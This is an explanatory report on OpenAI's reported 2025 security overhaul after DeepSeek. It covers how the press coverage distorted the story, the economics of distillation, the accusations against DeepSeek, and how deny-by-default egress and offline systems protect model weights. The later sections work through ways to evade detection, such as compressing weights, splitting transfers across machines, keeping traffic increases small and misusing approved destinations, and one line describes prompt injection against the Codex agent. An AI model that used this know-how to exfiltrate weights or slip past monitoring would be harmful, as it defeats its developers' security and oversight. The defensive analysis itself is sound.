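# OpenAI's reported tightening of internal security in 2025, after DeepSeek

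## What the press reported in July 2025

In early July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had overhauled its internal security. According to unnamed people close to the company, OpenAI let fewer employees see sensitive work, used fingerprint readers to control access to parts of its premises, kept some computers off the internet, and vetted staff more closely. They said the work began in 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a model that competed with OpenAI's.

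OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time of the report. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have since allowed it to become a public benefit corporation in return for 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. OpenAI therefore has a duty to two states, as well as a commercial motive, to take those decisions seriously.

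### What OpenAI has to protect

A rival could want three different things from OpenAI, and each leaves the company by its own route.

- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Whoever holds the file can run the model: a thief who copied the weights of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024, onto a sufficiently powerful cluster of chips could use o1 there without OpenAI's knowledge.
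- Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model. An engineer who moves to a competitor and remembers which training method worked has taken one along, without copying a single file.
- Outputs are the answers that OpenAI sells. A customer who saves a million of ChatGPT's replies can train another model on them, a practice called distillation, and never comes near the weights. This is what OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of having done; DeepSeek had not commented when the reports appeared.

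Some of the coverage did not distinguish between stolen model weights and stolen algorithms. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, an article for the technology site Maginative, warned that buyers of stolen algorithms could use them almost immediately. That is true of weights, but someone with only an algorithmic secret would still have to pay for a training run, which is the expensive part of building a frontier model.

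In its June 2024 announcement of a new board member, OpenAI had already listed its "sensitive model weights" among the things it had to secure, along with its training supercomputers and its customers' data (OpenAI, 2024).

### The report, claim by claim

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* carries the opening paragraphs of the Financial Times article, which contain the two most clearly attributed claims. "Several people close to" the company told the newspaper that recent changes included stricter controls on sensitive information and enhanced vetting of staff. None of the coverage describes what OpenAI checks, or whether it vets current employees as well as applicants.

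The reports give more detail on how OpenAI controls information. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) has the fullest paraphrase of the policy, which OpenAI internally calls "information tenting". Only a small circle of employees may work on a leading research project, and before discussing it they must check that the other person is in the same "tent". While OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, this applied to conversations in the open-plan office. One person told the Financial Times that things became "very tight", and that "you either had everything or nothing". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the same person added that the company had since learned to give people access to the projects they needed without opening others to them.

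Cryptopolitan wrote that OpenAI keeps much of its proprietary technology on systems with no connection to the internet or wider networks. It also described a "deny-by-default egress policy", which blocks every outgoing connection unless someone has approved it, and said the policy was meant to protect the model weights.

The physical measures are fingerprint readers on certain rooms in the San Francisco office and tighter security at data centres, which house the computers that train and run models. The coverage gives almost no detail about the data centre measures. The company had also hired more security staff. A person close to the security team said that OpenAI had been "aggressively" expanding its security personnel and practices, including its cyber security teams. OODA Loop and SiliconANGLE mention additional safeguards against distillation, but neither describes any of them.

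Other outlets' coverage dates the Financial Times article to 7 or 8 July 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI tightens the screws on security to keep away prying eyes* (2025), which summarises the article, has the date 7 July in its web address. Benzinga's *After DeepSeek Scandal, OpenAI Locks Down Its Labs With Fingerprints, Firewalls* (2025) is time-stamped 4:54 a.m. on 8 July, and SiliconANGLE, writing later that day, said the newspaper's report had come out "today". The article was therefore public by 7 July, American time. If it appeared in the American evening, it was already 8 July in London, which would explain both dates.

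### What OpenAI said on the record

The only OpenAI statement quoted in the coverage came from a spokesperson, who told the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" and wanted to lead the industry. The coverage quotes no named employee or spokesperson confirming or disputing the fingerprint readers, the offline systems or the network rule. TechCrunch asked the company for comment. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* also asked, but received no answer.

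The spokesperson also issued a denial, which the outlets paraphrase differently. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI insisted that it was not responding to any specific breach. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* uses "a specific incident" instead, and Cryptopolitan uses "any single incident". Cryptopolitan's opening lines also report that the company denied acting because of competition at all.

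If OpenAI denied only a breach, the denial is consistent with the unnamed sources' account. Distillation involves no break-in, so DeepSeek could have frightened the company into moving faster without anyone stealing a file. If the denial covered any incident, it is harder to reconcile with the person close to the security team who said that the DeepSeek episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". Even then, both can be true, since an event can speed up a programme that began before it. The two accounts differ in emphasis in a way that suits each speaker, as a company has little reason to say publicly that a competitor caught it unprepared.

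### When the work began, and who led it

According to OODA Loop, the effort had been under way "since last year", meaning 2024. McKay puts the start in the summer of 2024 but gives no source for the season. The effort accelerated after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. The coverage gives no starting dates for the fingerprint readers, the offline systems or the network rule, so it is unclear which of them OpenAI introduced before that release. Tenting, the measure described in most detail in the report, governed the work on o1, which OpenAI developed in 2024. It therefore predates DeepSeek's release, which supposedly set off the clampdown.

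The careers of the three people whom the coverage names point the same way.

Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined OpenAI's board on 13 June 2024. He had led both the National Security Agency, whose duties include protecting the government's own networks, and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. OpenAI announced that he would first sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. He joined as a director with a duty of oversight, so Cryptopolitan was wrong to place him in the executive team.

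Dane Stuckey had been chief information security officer at Palantir, a data-analysis company with extensive military and government business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reported his appointment to the same post at OpenAI in mid-October 2024. He was to share the post with Matt Knight, which most of the 2025 coverage left out.

According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down* (2026), Knight had joined far earlier, in 2020, as the company's first security employee, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory preparing to launch GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that he was promoted to chief information security officer in September 2024, shortly after the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left. By July 2025, according to Cryptopolitan, he was vice president of security products and led work on using OpenAI's own language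 models to defend against attacks. Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, an announcement of a talk by Knight, also lists that as his current title and chief information security officer as a former one. He announced on 26 January 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI.

Two of the three appointments date from 2024 and the third from 2020, so none can have been a response to the model DeepSeek released in January 2025, although several outlets listed Stuckey's and Nakasone's appointments as part of the clampdown. The dates support a less prominent point in the Financial Times account, that OpenAI was already strengthening its security before the model's release.

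### How the claims changed in retelling

Other outlets that summarised the article described the measures as more extensive than the article had. The clearest examples are the two physical measures, the fingerprint readers and the offline machines.

| Outlet | Where the fingerprint readers are | What is offline |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptopolitan | certain rooms in the San Francisco office | much of the proprietary technology |
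| SiliconANGLE | sensitive labs | portions of the infrastructure |
| McKay | certain office areas | the most sensitive technology |
| TechRadar | offices | proprietary technologies |
| City AM | no place given | sensitive projects, o1 among them |

Cryptopolitan's report suggests a few locked rooms inside an ordinary office, while TechRadar's suggests a fingerprint check at the front door. These policies would differ greatly in cost and in what they would stop. Cryptopolitan's version is probably closest to the original, because it is the most specific and covers the fewest doors, and a summariser is more likely to drop a qualifying word than to invent one.

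The newspaper City AM wrote that sensitive projects, including "last year's" o1, "are now developed" in isolated offline environments, but OpenAI had finished developing o1 in 2024. The other summaries cite o1 as an example of tenting, a rule about who could discuss the project, and separately describe the offline systems as a place to keep proprietary technology. City AM seems to have combined the two into a much stronger claim, that OpenAI built a frontier model on machines without internet access. Nothing else in the coverage supports that claim.

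The Decoder also conflated the network rule with the offline systems, reporting that OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless they receive explicit approval for internet access. A machine that can go online once somebody approves it is a connected machine with a restriction. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, an article for the site Futurism, wrote that the company's computers in general "are cut off from the wider internet". He also wrote that the Financial Times had reported security airlocks like those in industrial cleanrooms. The other summaries mention no airlocks, and the word may be a misreading of "air gap", the usual term for separating a computer from outside networks.

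Some outlets also changed dates, causes and the description of a source. Particle.news' *OpenAI Completes Comprehensive Security Overhaul to Shield AI Models* dated the new framework's launch to early July, which is when the newspaper published its report, not when OpenAI acted. Cryptopolitan presented tenting as part of a clampdown that the DeepSeek incident "sparked", but two paragraphs later illustrated it with Strawberry, a project from the year before. SiliconANGLE attributes a quote about having "everything or nothing" to "one person". Cryptopolitan attributes it to an "employee", though the speaker could equally have been a former employee, a contractor or an investor.

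TechCrunch, in the full text that BDTechTube reposted, suggested that OpenAI might also have tightened security because it was worried about American competitors hiring away its researchers and about leaks of remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Wilkins named Meta as the competitor and also guessed that the government might be imposing stricter standards on companies with defence contracts. These are reasonable conjectures, but neither TechCrunch nor Wilkins attributed them to anyone at OpenAI.

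### Why a dozen articles amount to one source

Nearly all of the many articles about OpenAI's security overhaul depend on the same Financial Times article, so their agreement on the main points is not independent confirmation. TechRadar took its account of o1 from TechCrunch, which took it from the Financial Times, and BDTechTube copied TechCrunch outright. SiliconANGLE, McKay, Wilkins, The Decoder and AI News all credit the newspaper directly, and the same anonymous remarks recur across the articles. None of these outlets identifies its own source for any of the measures, so they would all have repeated a mistake by the Financial Times about, for example, how many rooms have a fingerprint reader.

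The only independent witnesses are therefore the people who talked to the Financial Times. The coverage says there were "several" and indicates the position of only one, who was near the security team. There are still good reasons to believe the outline of their account. The newspaper put its findings to OpenAI before publishing, and the company's reply, as far as the coverage relays it, disputed the cause but did not dispute the measures. The remark about having everything or nothing also comes with a complaint, which someone inventing praise for the company's security would be unlikely to include. The anonymous accounts give no figures for the extent of the measures, such as how many systems are offline or how many employees went through new vetting, and OpenAI has offered none in reply.

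Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI had dismissed some members of its insider risk team, which works to keep model weights and similar material from reaching outsiders. OpenAI confirmed the changes to The Information. The confirmation establishes that the company had such a team, but it does not corroborate the details about fingerprints, tents or blocked connections, for which the Financial Times remains the only original source in the July coverage.

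## What distillation takes, and what internal security can do about it

The measures that the Financial Times described in July 2025 protect rooms, files and conversations inside OpenAI. Distillation does not require access to any of these, since anyone with a customer account can do it remotely. Whether DeepSeek's alleged distillation gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its internal security depends on how the technique works and how much of the allegation is true.

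### From a prompt to a copy

Suppose a developer wants its own model to solve competition mathematics as well as o1 does. It gathers thousands of problems with known answers and writes a program that sends them to o1 through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets paying customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The program saves each reply with its problem. The developer discards the replies that end in a wrong answer and uses the rest to fine-tune its own model, which means further training a model that can already read and write.

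During fine-tuning, the developer's model (the student) has to predict the reply from o1 (the teacher) one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the training software computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 10% and only 0.1 for a probability of 90%. The software then adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and works through the whole collection this way, usually more than once. With enough varied examples, the student starts to solve new problems the way the teacher does.

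Companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, as Toner (2026) pointed out in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Academics also distil commercial models for research. The companies mostly accept that, but they object when a distilled model competes with their own.

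Toner told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, though it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own. The student model has its own weights, which may differ in number and arrangement from those of the teacher model it learns from. It imitates the teacher best on the kinds of question the developer thought to ask, whereas stolen weights would reproduce the teacher's behavior on every kind of question.

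Distillation also reveals little about how OpenAI trained the teacher, including which rewards and data it used. These are algorithmic secrets, which Toner observed may fit in a single sentence. The central idea of DeepSeek's R1 model, which DeepSeek chose to publish, is about that short: reward the model when its final answer is right, and let it find its own way of reasoning.

### What 800,000 answers would cost

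DeepSeek has documented a large distillation of its own models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that introduced the model, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning six smaller models on 804,745 samples. The six were openly available Qwen and Llama models, made by Alibaba and Meta. About 600,000 of the samples were worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1. The team generated several replies to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so samples covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came largely from the data and outputs of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

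The paper gives the number of samples and their average length, which is enough to estimate what an OpenAI customer would have paid for the same amount of text. The last column shows this estimate at an assumed price of $60 per million tokens.

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens | Total tokens | Cost at $60 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 billion | $145,000 |
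| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 billion | $94,000 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 billion | $3,000 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 billion | $2,000 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 billion | $15,000 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 billion | $259,000 |

A rougher calculation, with 800,000 samples of 5,000 tokens each, gives 4 billion tokens and a cost of $240,000. The real cost would be higher because a buyer also pays for the wrong answers it throws away. If half the replies failed the check, the cost would double. A buyer also could not have obtained all of this text from o1. DeepSeek's samples are long because they include the model's reasoning, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, as Nolan (2025) noted in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*.

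DeepSeek put its own cost of making the samples at about $10,000 of computing time, roughly a twenty-sixth of the hypothetical purchase. It could make them that cheaply only because it had already spent $202,000 of computing time on R1-Zero, the experimental model that came before R1, and about $6 million on the underlying base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A developer without a reasoning model would save the most by buying the answers, since it would also skip the work of finding out how to train one. The purchase would have cost about a quarter of a million dollars, which a serious competitor could have afforded.

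### The accusation of January 2025

About a week after R1 appeared, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model*. OpenAI declined to give details.

OpenAI's longer statement to other outlets was more careful than many of the headlines. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI knew groups in China were trying to replicate American models, by distillation among other methods. The spokesperson said only that OpenAI was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

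"Inappropriately" refers to a breach of OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, as Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* explained. It is less clear whether distillation can also count as trade secret theft. Toner thought it might, to the extent that it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

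David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further than OpenAI, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. In the same interview, he called intellectual property theft only "possible". Nolan asked OpenAI for the evidence, and the company again declined. Sacks may have seen material that isn't public, but he did not describe it, so outsiders can't check his claim.

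The most concrete claim came from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025). They said that in the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, noticed people using suspicious accounts to pull large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed these people "may be linked" to DeepSeek, and Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating. Bloomberg called this "exfiltrating" data, which usually suggests a break-in, but it described access through the same API that ordinary customers use.

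The timing is plausible, since OpenAI had released a preview of o1 that September and DeepSeek released V3 in December and R1 in January. But for those accounts to have contributed to R1, DeepSeek must have controlled them and trained on the data they collected, and that training must have made R1 better. Bloomberg's sources addressed only whether DeepSeek controlled the accounts, and said only that it may have.

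Some commentators thought the complaint was hypocritical because OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work. 404 Media made the point in its headline, *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data*, and Axios noted that the New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for using their material without permission or payment. Even if they are right, that has no bearing on what DeepSeek did.

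### DeepSeek's answer

In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

Guo and colleagues did concede a weaker connection. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on web pages and e-books, and some of those pages, they wrote, contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may therefore have absorbed some of OpenAI's knowledge indirectly. The team said it had not intentionally added text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of this initial training. Any developer that trains on a recent copy of the web will have the same problem.

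Their best evidence is the training method. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software scores each attempt and makes the successful ones more likely. The software checked whether the answer was right and in the required format, and the model had no example solutions to copy. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had tried the method, and their results suggested to him that it worked well enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

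The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that this kind of trial and error works only if the base model already gives correct answers some of the time. Training then makes the correct answer the most probable one. The method does not explain how the base model gained that initial ability, and text from OpenAI's models on the web could have helped. The denial to the referees, as reported, covers only reasoning examples, not the 200,000 other samples, some of which came from V3's training data. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so outsiders cannot check either point.

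According to the paper's appendix, DeepSeek took the full o1 model's test scores from OpenAI's published reports because using the o1 API was "challenging in mainland China". The paper gives no such explanation for its scores for GPT-4o and o1-mini, two other OpenAI models, which suggests that DeepSeek could access those. DeepSeek could still have reached o1 through an intermediary abroad, and OpenAI later accused DeepSeek employees of getting access that way.

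### How the accusation hardened

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, in much firmer language than it had used a year earlier. OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers" that hid where requests came from. It also claimed to know that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters report carried by The News, quotes the memo. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

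Bloomberg's account of the memo, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), quoted OpenAI's description of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security think tank, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using unauthorised resellers of its services.

The memo went further than OpenAI had in January 2025 by attributing specific conduct to DeepSeek's employees. A company can see such conduct in its own account records, but it cannot see what DeepSeek did with the text afterwards. The quoted passages are also about continuing activity, and most of them would be true even if R1 had made no use of OpenAI's models.

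Others soon stated the original suspicion as fact. FDD wrote in its brief that OpenAI and Microsoft had "claimed" in January 2025 that R1 was partly a product of ChatGPT, although OpenAI had said only that it was reviewing indications of this. In written testimony to the same House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood wrote that DeepSeek "carried out the first highly publicized distillation attack" to create R1. That month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He described the result more modestly than the word "theft" suggests, as products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

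By the autumn of 2026 the accusations covered other companies and newer models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, on 30 September. OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning that had been under way since July. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and tied a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

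In October The Information, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had both relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their latest models. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, none of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters. IBTimes UK cautioned that nobody had published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that similar outputs alone do not prove copying. Still, at least some Chinese developers are very likely distilling American models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have each reported it separately. How much DeepSeek's R1 relied on distillation in 2024 remains unproven.

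### What OpenAI can do about its customers

The defences that work against distillation control what passes between the model and the customer. OpenAI already had one when it launched o1, because it showed only the model's reply and withheld the reasoning. This denies a distiller the most instructive part of the text, the reasoning that makes DeepSeek's mathematics samples run to 6,000 tokens. The defence is partial because the replies also proceed step by step, and Nolan noted that they might be enough to help train a rival. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 was an attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning as well.

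In April 2025, three months after R1's release, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations seeking API access to certain advanced models. The checks make it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts. They do much less to stop a reseller who passes the check honestly and then sells access to someone else, one of the routes OpenAI described to Congress in February 2026.

OpenAI also bans accounts. In January 2025 it told Nolan that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had revoked access for the accounts involved. Such accounts are hard to recognise. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Toner told the Senate that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. That is about 670 exchanges per account. At this rate a distiller could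 collect DeepSeek's 800,000 samples with some 1,200 accounts, each of which would look like a fairly busy customer. Filters tight enough to catch them all will also block legitimate businesses, and Toner warned that this would put American companies at a commercial disadvantage.

Better detection seems to help. In October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data lost to distillers by about 90% to 99%. If the company's early estimate is right, a campaign that would have collected 800,000 samples now gets between 8,000 and 80,000. Even 8,000 may be useful to a competent developer, since Guo and colleagues used only "thousands" of worked examples to start R1's training before reinforcement learning. The unnamed sources relayed by IBTimes UK also said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

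A provider can also decline to sell a capability, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query. OpenAI told Nolan that its countermeasures included "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models". Withholding a model costs the company revenue, though, so it can only be a temporary defence for most products.

### Does distillation justify locked doors?

OpenAI did not publicly argue that it needed tighter internal security because DeepSeek had distilled its models, though much of the July 2025 coverage invites that inference. Its spokesperson denied that the changes were a response to any particular breach or incident.

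The inference starts from the claim that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. Later allegations make that claim more likely than it looked in January 2025, but OpenAI has not published conclusive evidence.

It also assumes that the outputs contributed substantially to R1, and the case for that is weaker. The reinforcement learning results suggest that DeepSeek could have built R1 without the outputs, and Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers had stayed so close behind American ones.

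R1 mattered commercially. DeepSeek let anyone download a model that competed with o1, and by September 2025 people had done so 10.9 million times from Hugging Face alone.

Tighter internal security would not have prevented the loss. Even if OpenAI had installed every reported measure in 2023, the people using the suspicious accounts in autumn 2024 could have done the same thing. Fingerprint readers cannot stop distillers, who do not need to enter OpenAI's offices. Tenting kept Strawberry secret among employees, but once OpenAI released it as o1, any customer could save its replies. Blocking unapproved network connections does not help either, because OpenAI has to approve the connections that deliver answers to paying customers.

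One reply is that the episode changed OpenAI's view of its adversaries. A competitor that will evade access restrictions and break a contract might also recruit an employee or buy stolen files. This is a reasonable worry for a security team, and it fits the unnamed sources' account that the work sped up after R1. But it explains OpenAI's greater concern better than its choice of measures. Breaking terms of service is far more common and far less risky than espionage, so a competitor's willingness to do it is weak evidence that it would also spy.

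A stronger reply is that distillation makes secrets more valuable. R1 came out four months after the preview of o1. If a competitor can come close to a released model that quickly, by whatever means, then OpenAI's lead consists mostly of what it has not released: the next model, the methods behind it, and the reasoning that it hides from customers. OpenAI's remark to Nolan about choosing which capabilities to release fits this view. A withheld capability is safe from distillers only as long as it stays inside the company.

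An employee with access to an unreleased model, or to logs of a released model's hidden reasoning, could copy the text that a distiller wants and cannot buy. At roughly four characters per token, 4.3 billion tokens take up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, whereas a leading model's weights fill several terabytes. No source reports that anyone has done this at OpenAI, but distillation from text copied by insiders is the only form that restricted access, offline systems and blocked connections could prevent.

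The case for internal secrecy is stronger if DeepSeek told the referees the truth. A developer that worked out R1's recipe for itself could use a leaked sentence about training methods within weeks, while one that could only imitate would gain little because it would lack the skill to act on it. On that reading, OpenAI had good reason to protect its research from DeepSeek even if DeepSeek had never copied its models' answers.

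## Deny-by-default network egress and offline systems

Anyone who steals OpenAI's weights has to move a very large file out of the company. Two of the measures reported in July 2025, the deny-by-default egress policy and the offline systems, are meant to prevent that transfer. OpenAI had publicly described its egress policy 13 months before the Financial Times article appeared. The offline systems are harder to identify, because OpenAI had also explained why its most valuable files need to be online.

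### One request under two rules

Egress is traffic leaving a network. Suppose a program on one of OpenAI's research machines tries to send a file to a server unknown to the company. The machine looks up the server's numerical address and asks to open a connection. Before the request reaches the internet, a firewall checks the destination against a list of approved destinations.

Under an allow-by-default rule, the firewall blocks connections to listed destinations and allows all others. Most home networks work this way. A thief can get around the list by sending the file to a newly rented server, which is too new to have been listed.

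Under a deny-by-default rule, the firewall allows connections only to destinations on an approved list, called an allowlist. If someone tries to send a file to a server that isn't on the list, the firewall drops the request and none of the file leaves the network. It can also record the attempt so the security team can investigate. A researcher who needs to use that server has to ask for approval.

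The two rules treat known destinations alike and differ only for destinations nobody has considered in advance, which include most of the internet.

OpenAI uses the same default in Codex, its cloud-based programming agent. When it gave Codex internet access in June 2025, Sam Altman announced that the access was "off by default" (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). The documentation warned customers that turning it on could expose their code and secrets to exfiltration. It also warned of prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads, such as a web page. An open connection can therefore leak data even if every employee is honest.

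### What an allowlist cannot stop

A deny-by-default rule works best against bulk copying to an unknown host. An intruder who has taken over a research machine, or an employee running a script on it, cannot simply upload its contents. The rule also hampers malicious software that needs to contact its operator for instructions.

Deny-by-default egress is weaker when the thief can use an approved destination. Suppose the allowlist includes a public code-sharing site because researchers download software from it. Someone with an account on that site could upload files to it, and a firewall that checks only the address would let the files through. The company can permit downloads but block uploads, or keep its own copies of the software and remove the site from the list. Someone has to consider each approved destination separately, which is a good reason to have few of them.

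Egress filtering mainly protects weights and other large files, because an employee can leak smaller secrets without using the network. They can remember a training method, or capture an algorithmic secret in a single photograph of a screen. Photographing weights is impractical. If a screen showed 5,000 weights at a time, copying a model with a trillion of them would take 200 million pictures.

### Why two terabytes are hard to hide

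OpenAI does not publish the size of its flagship models. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, would take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) in a common format that uses 2 bytes per parameter. Copying it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, it would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

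| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the hypothetical model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
| Text equal to DeepSeek's 800,000 samples | 17 gigabytes | 2.3 minutes | 23 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| A short document on a training method | 100 kilobytes | under a second | under a second | under a second |

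At the fastest speed, a thief could finish overnight. At the slowest, defenders would have two and a half weeks to notice. The same limit would hardly delay someone stealing text for distillation and would make no difference to someone taking a document.

A thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 usually reduces the model's quality somewhat, but it makes the file a quarter of the size and shortens the slowest transfer to 4.6 days. The thief could also send parts of the file from many machines at once, so a speed limit has to apply to the research environment's total outbound traffic as well as to each machine.

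Restricting outbound traffic also makes theft easier to detect, because it leaves less ordinary traffic to hide the theft in. Suppose a research environment normally sends out 20 gigabytes a day. A leak at 10 megabits per second would add 108 gigabytes a day, raising the total to more than six times its usual size. A thief who kept the increase to 5% could take only 1 gigabyte a day and would need about five and a half years to copy 2 terabytes. If the environment normally sent out 20 terabytes a day, a 5% increase would be 1 terabyte, and the same theft would take two days.

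In May 2025, Anthropic said it was limiting the rate of outgoing traffic, which makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. Its systems can also detect unusual bandwidth use and block a suspected theft. Anthropic expected to eventually make the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems would struggle to get the weights out undetected, but it had not yet done so. The work also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its own systems. Anthropic designed this set of security measures for attackers who do not work for a state, a less demanding target than the foreign espionage that reportedly worried OpenAI.

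An allowlist restricts where data can go. If a thief finds a way to misuse an approved destination, a bandwidth limit can still restrict how much data they send there. OpenAI has publicly described its allowlist but has not said whether it also limits bandwidth.

The volume of outgoing data is a less useful signal on the servers that answer customers. At four bytes per token, 2 terabytes of weights is as much data as a billion answers of 500 tokens each. A service as popular as ChatGPT could plausibly send that many answers within days, so stolen weights might not stand out in the total traffic. They would still stand out if the company measured traffic to each recipient, since no ordinary customer receives a billion answers.

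### The network OpenAI described in 2024

On 5 June 2024, OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, an account of how it protected the supercomputers on which it trains its models. The nine listed contributors include Matt Knight, whom some of the 2025 coverage mentioned in connection with the clampdown. The company called unreleased weights the most important thing to protect in its research environments, and it also wanted to protect algorithmic secrets.

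A year before the press reported the rule, OpenAI wrote in the post that it had a "deny-by-default egress policy" and explicitly listed the external connections it allowed. Research programs could reach only those predefined hosts on the internet.

The research environment ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI managed its programs there with Kubernetes, software that distributes work across many machines, and set rules for how those programs could communicate with outside services. It used private links where it could, which connect two systems without sending their traffic over the public internet. A program that reaches its storage through a private link does not need an internet route to it, so each link meant one fewer entry on the allowlist. OpenAI used a private link for the storage that held its research weights, and more than one person had to approve access to that storage.

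Researchers reached the environment through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI also used gVisor, software that puts a barrier between a program and the machine running it. A misbehaving program has to get through that barrier before it can interfere with anything else on the machine.

The post covers only the research environment, not employees' laptops, the office network or the servers behind ChatGPT. OpenAI called it a "current snapshot" and expected the security features to change. It also wrote that research sometimes required exceptions, provided that other controls compensated, but it did not say how many it had granted or for how long. An allowlist with many exceptions protects much less than a short one, and outsiders cannot tell which OpenAI had.

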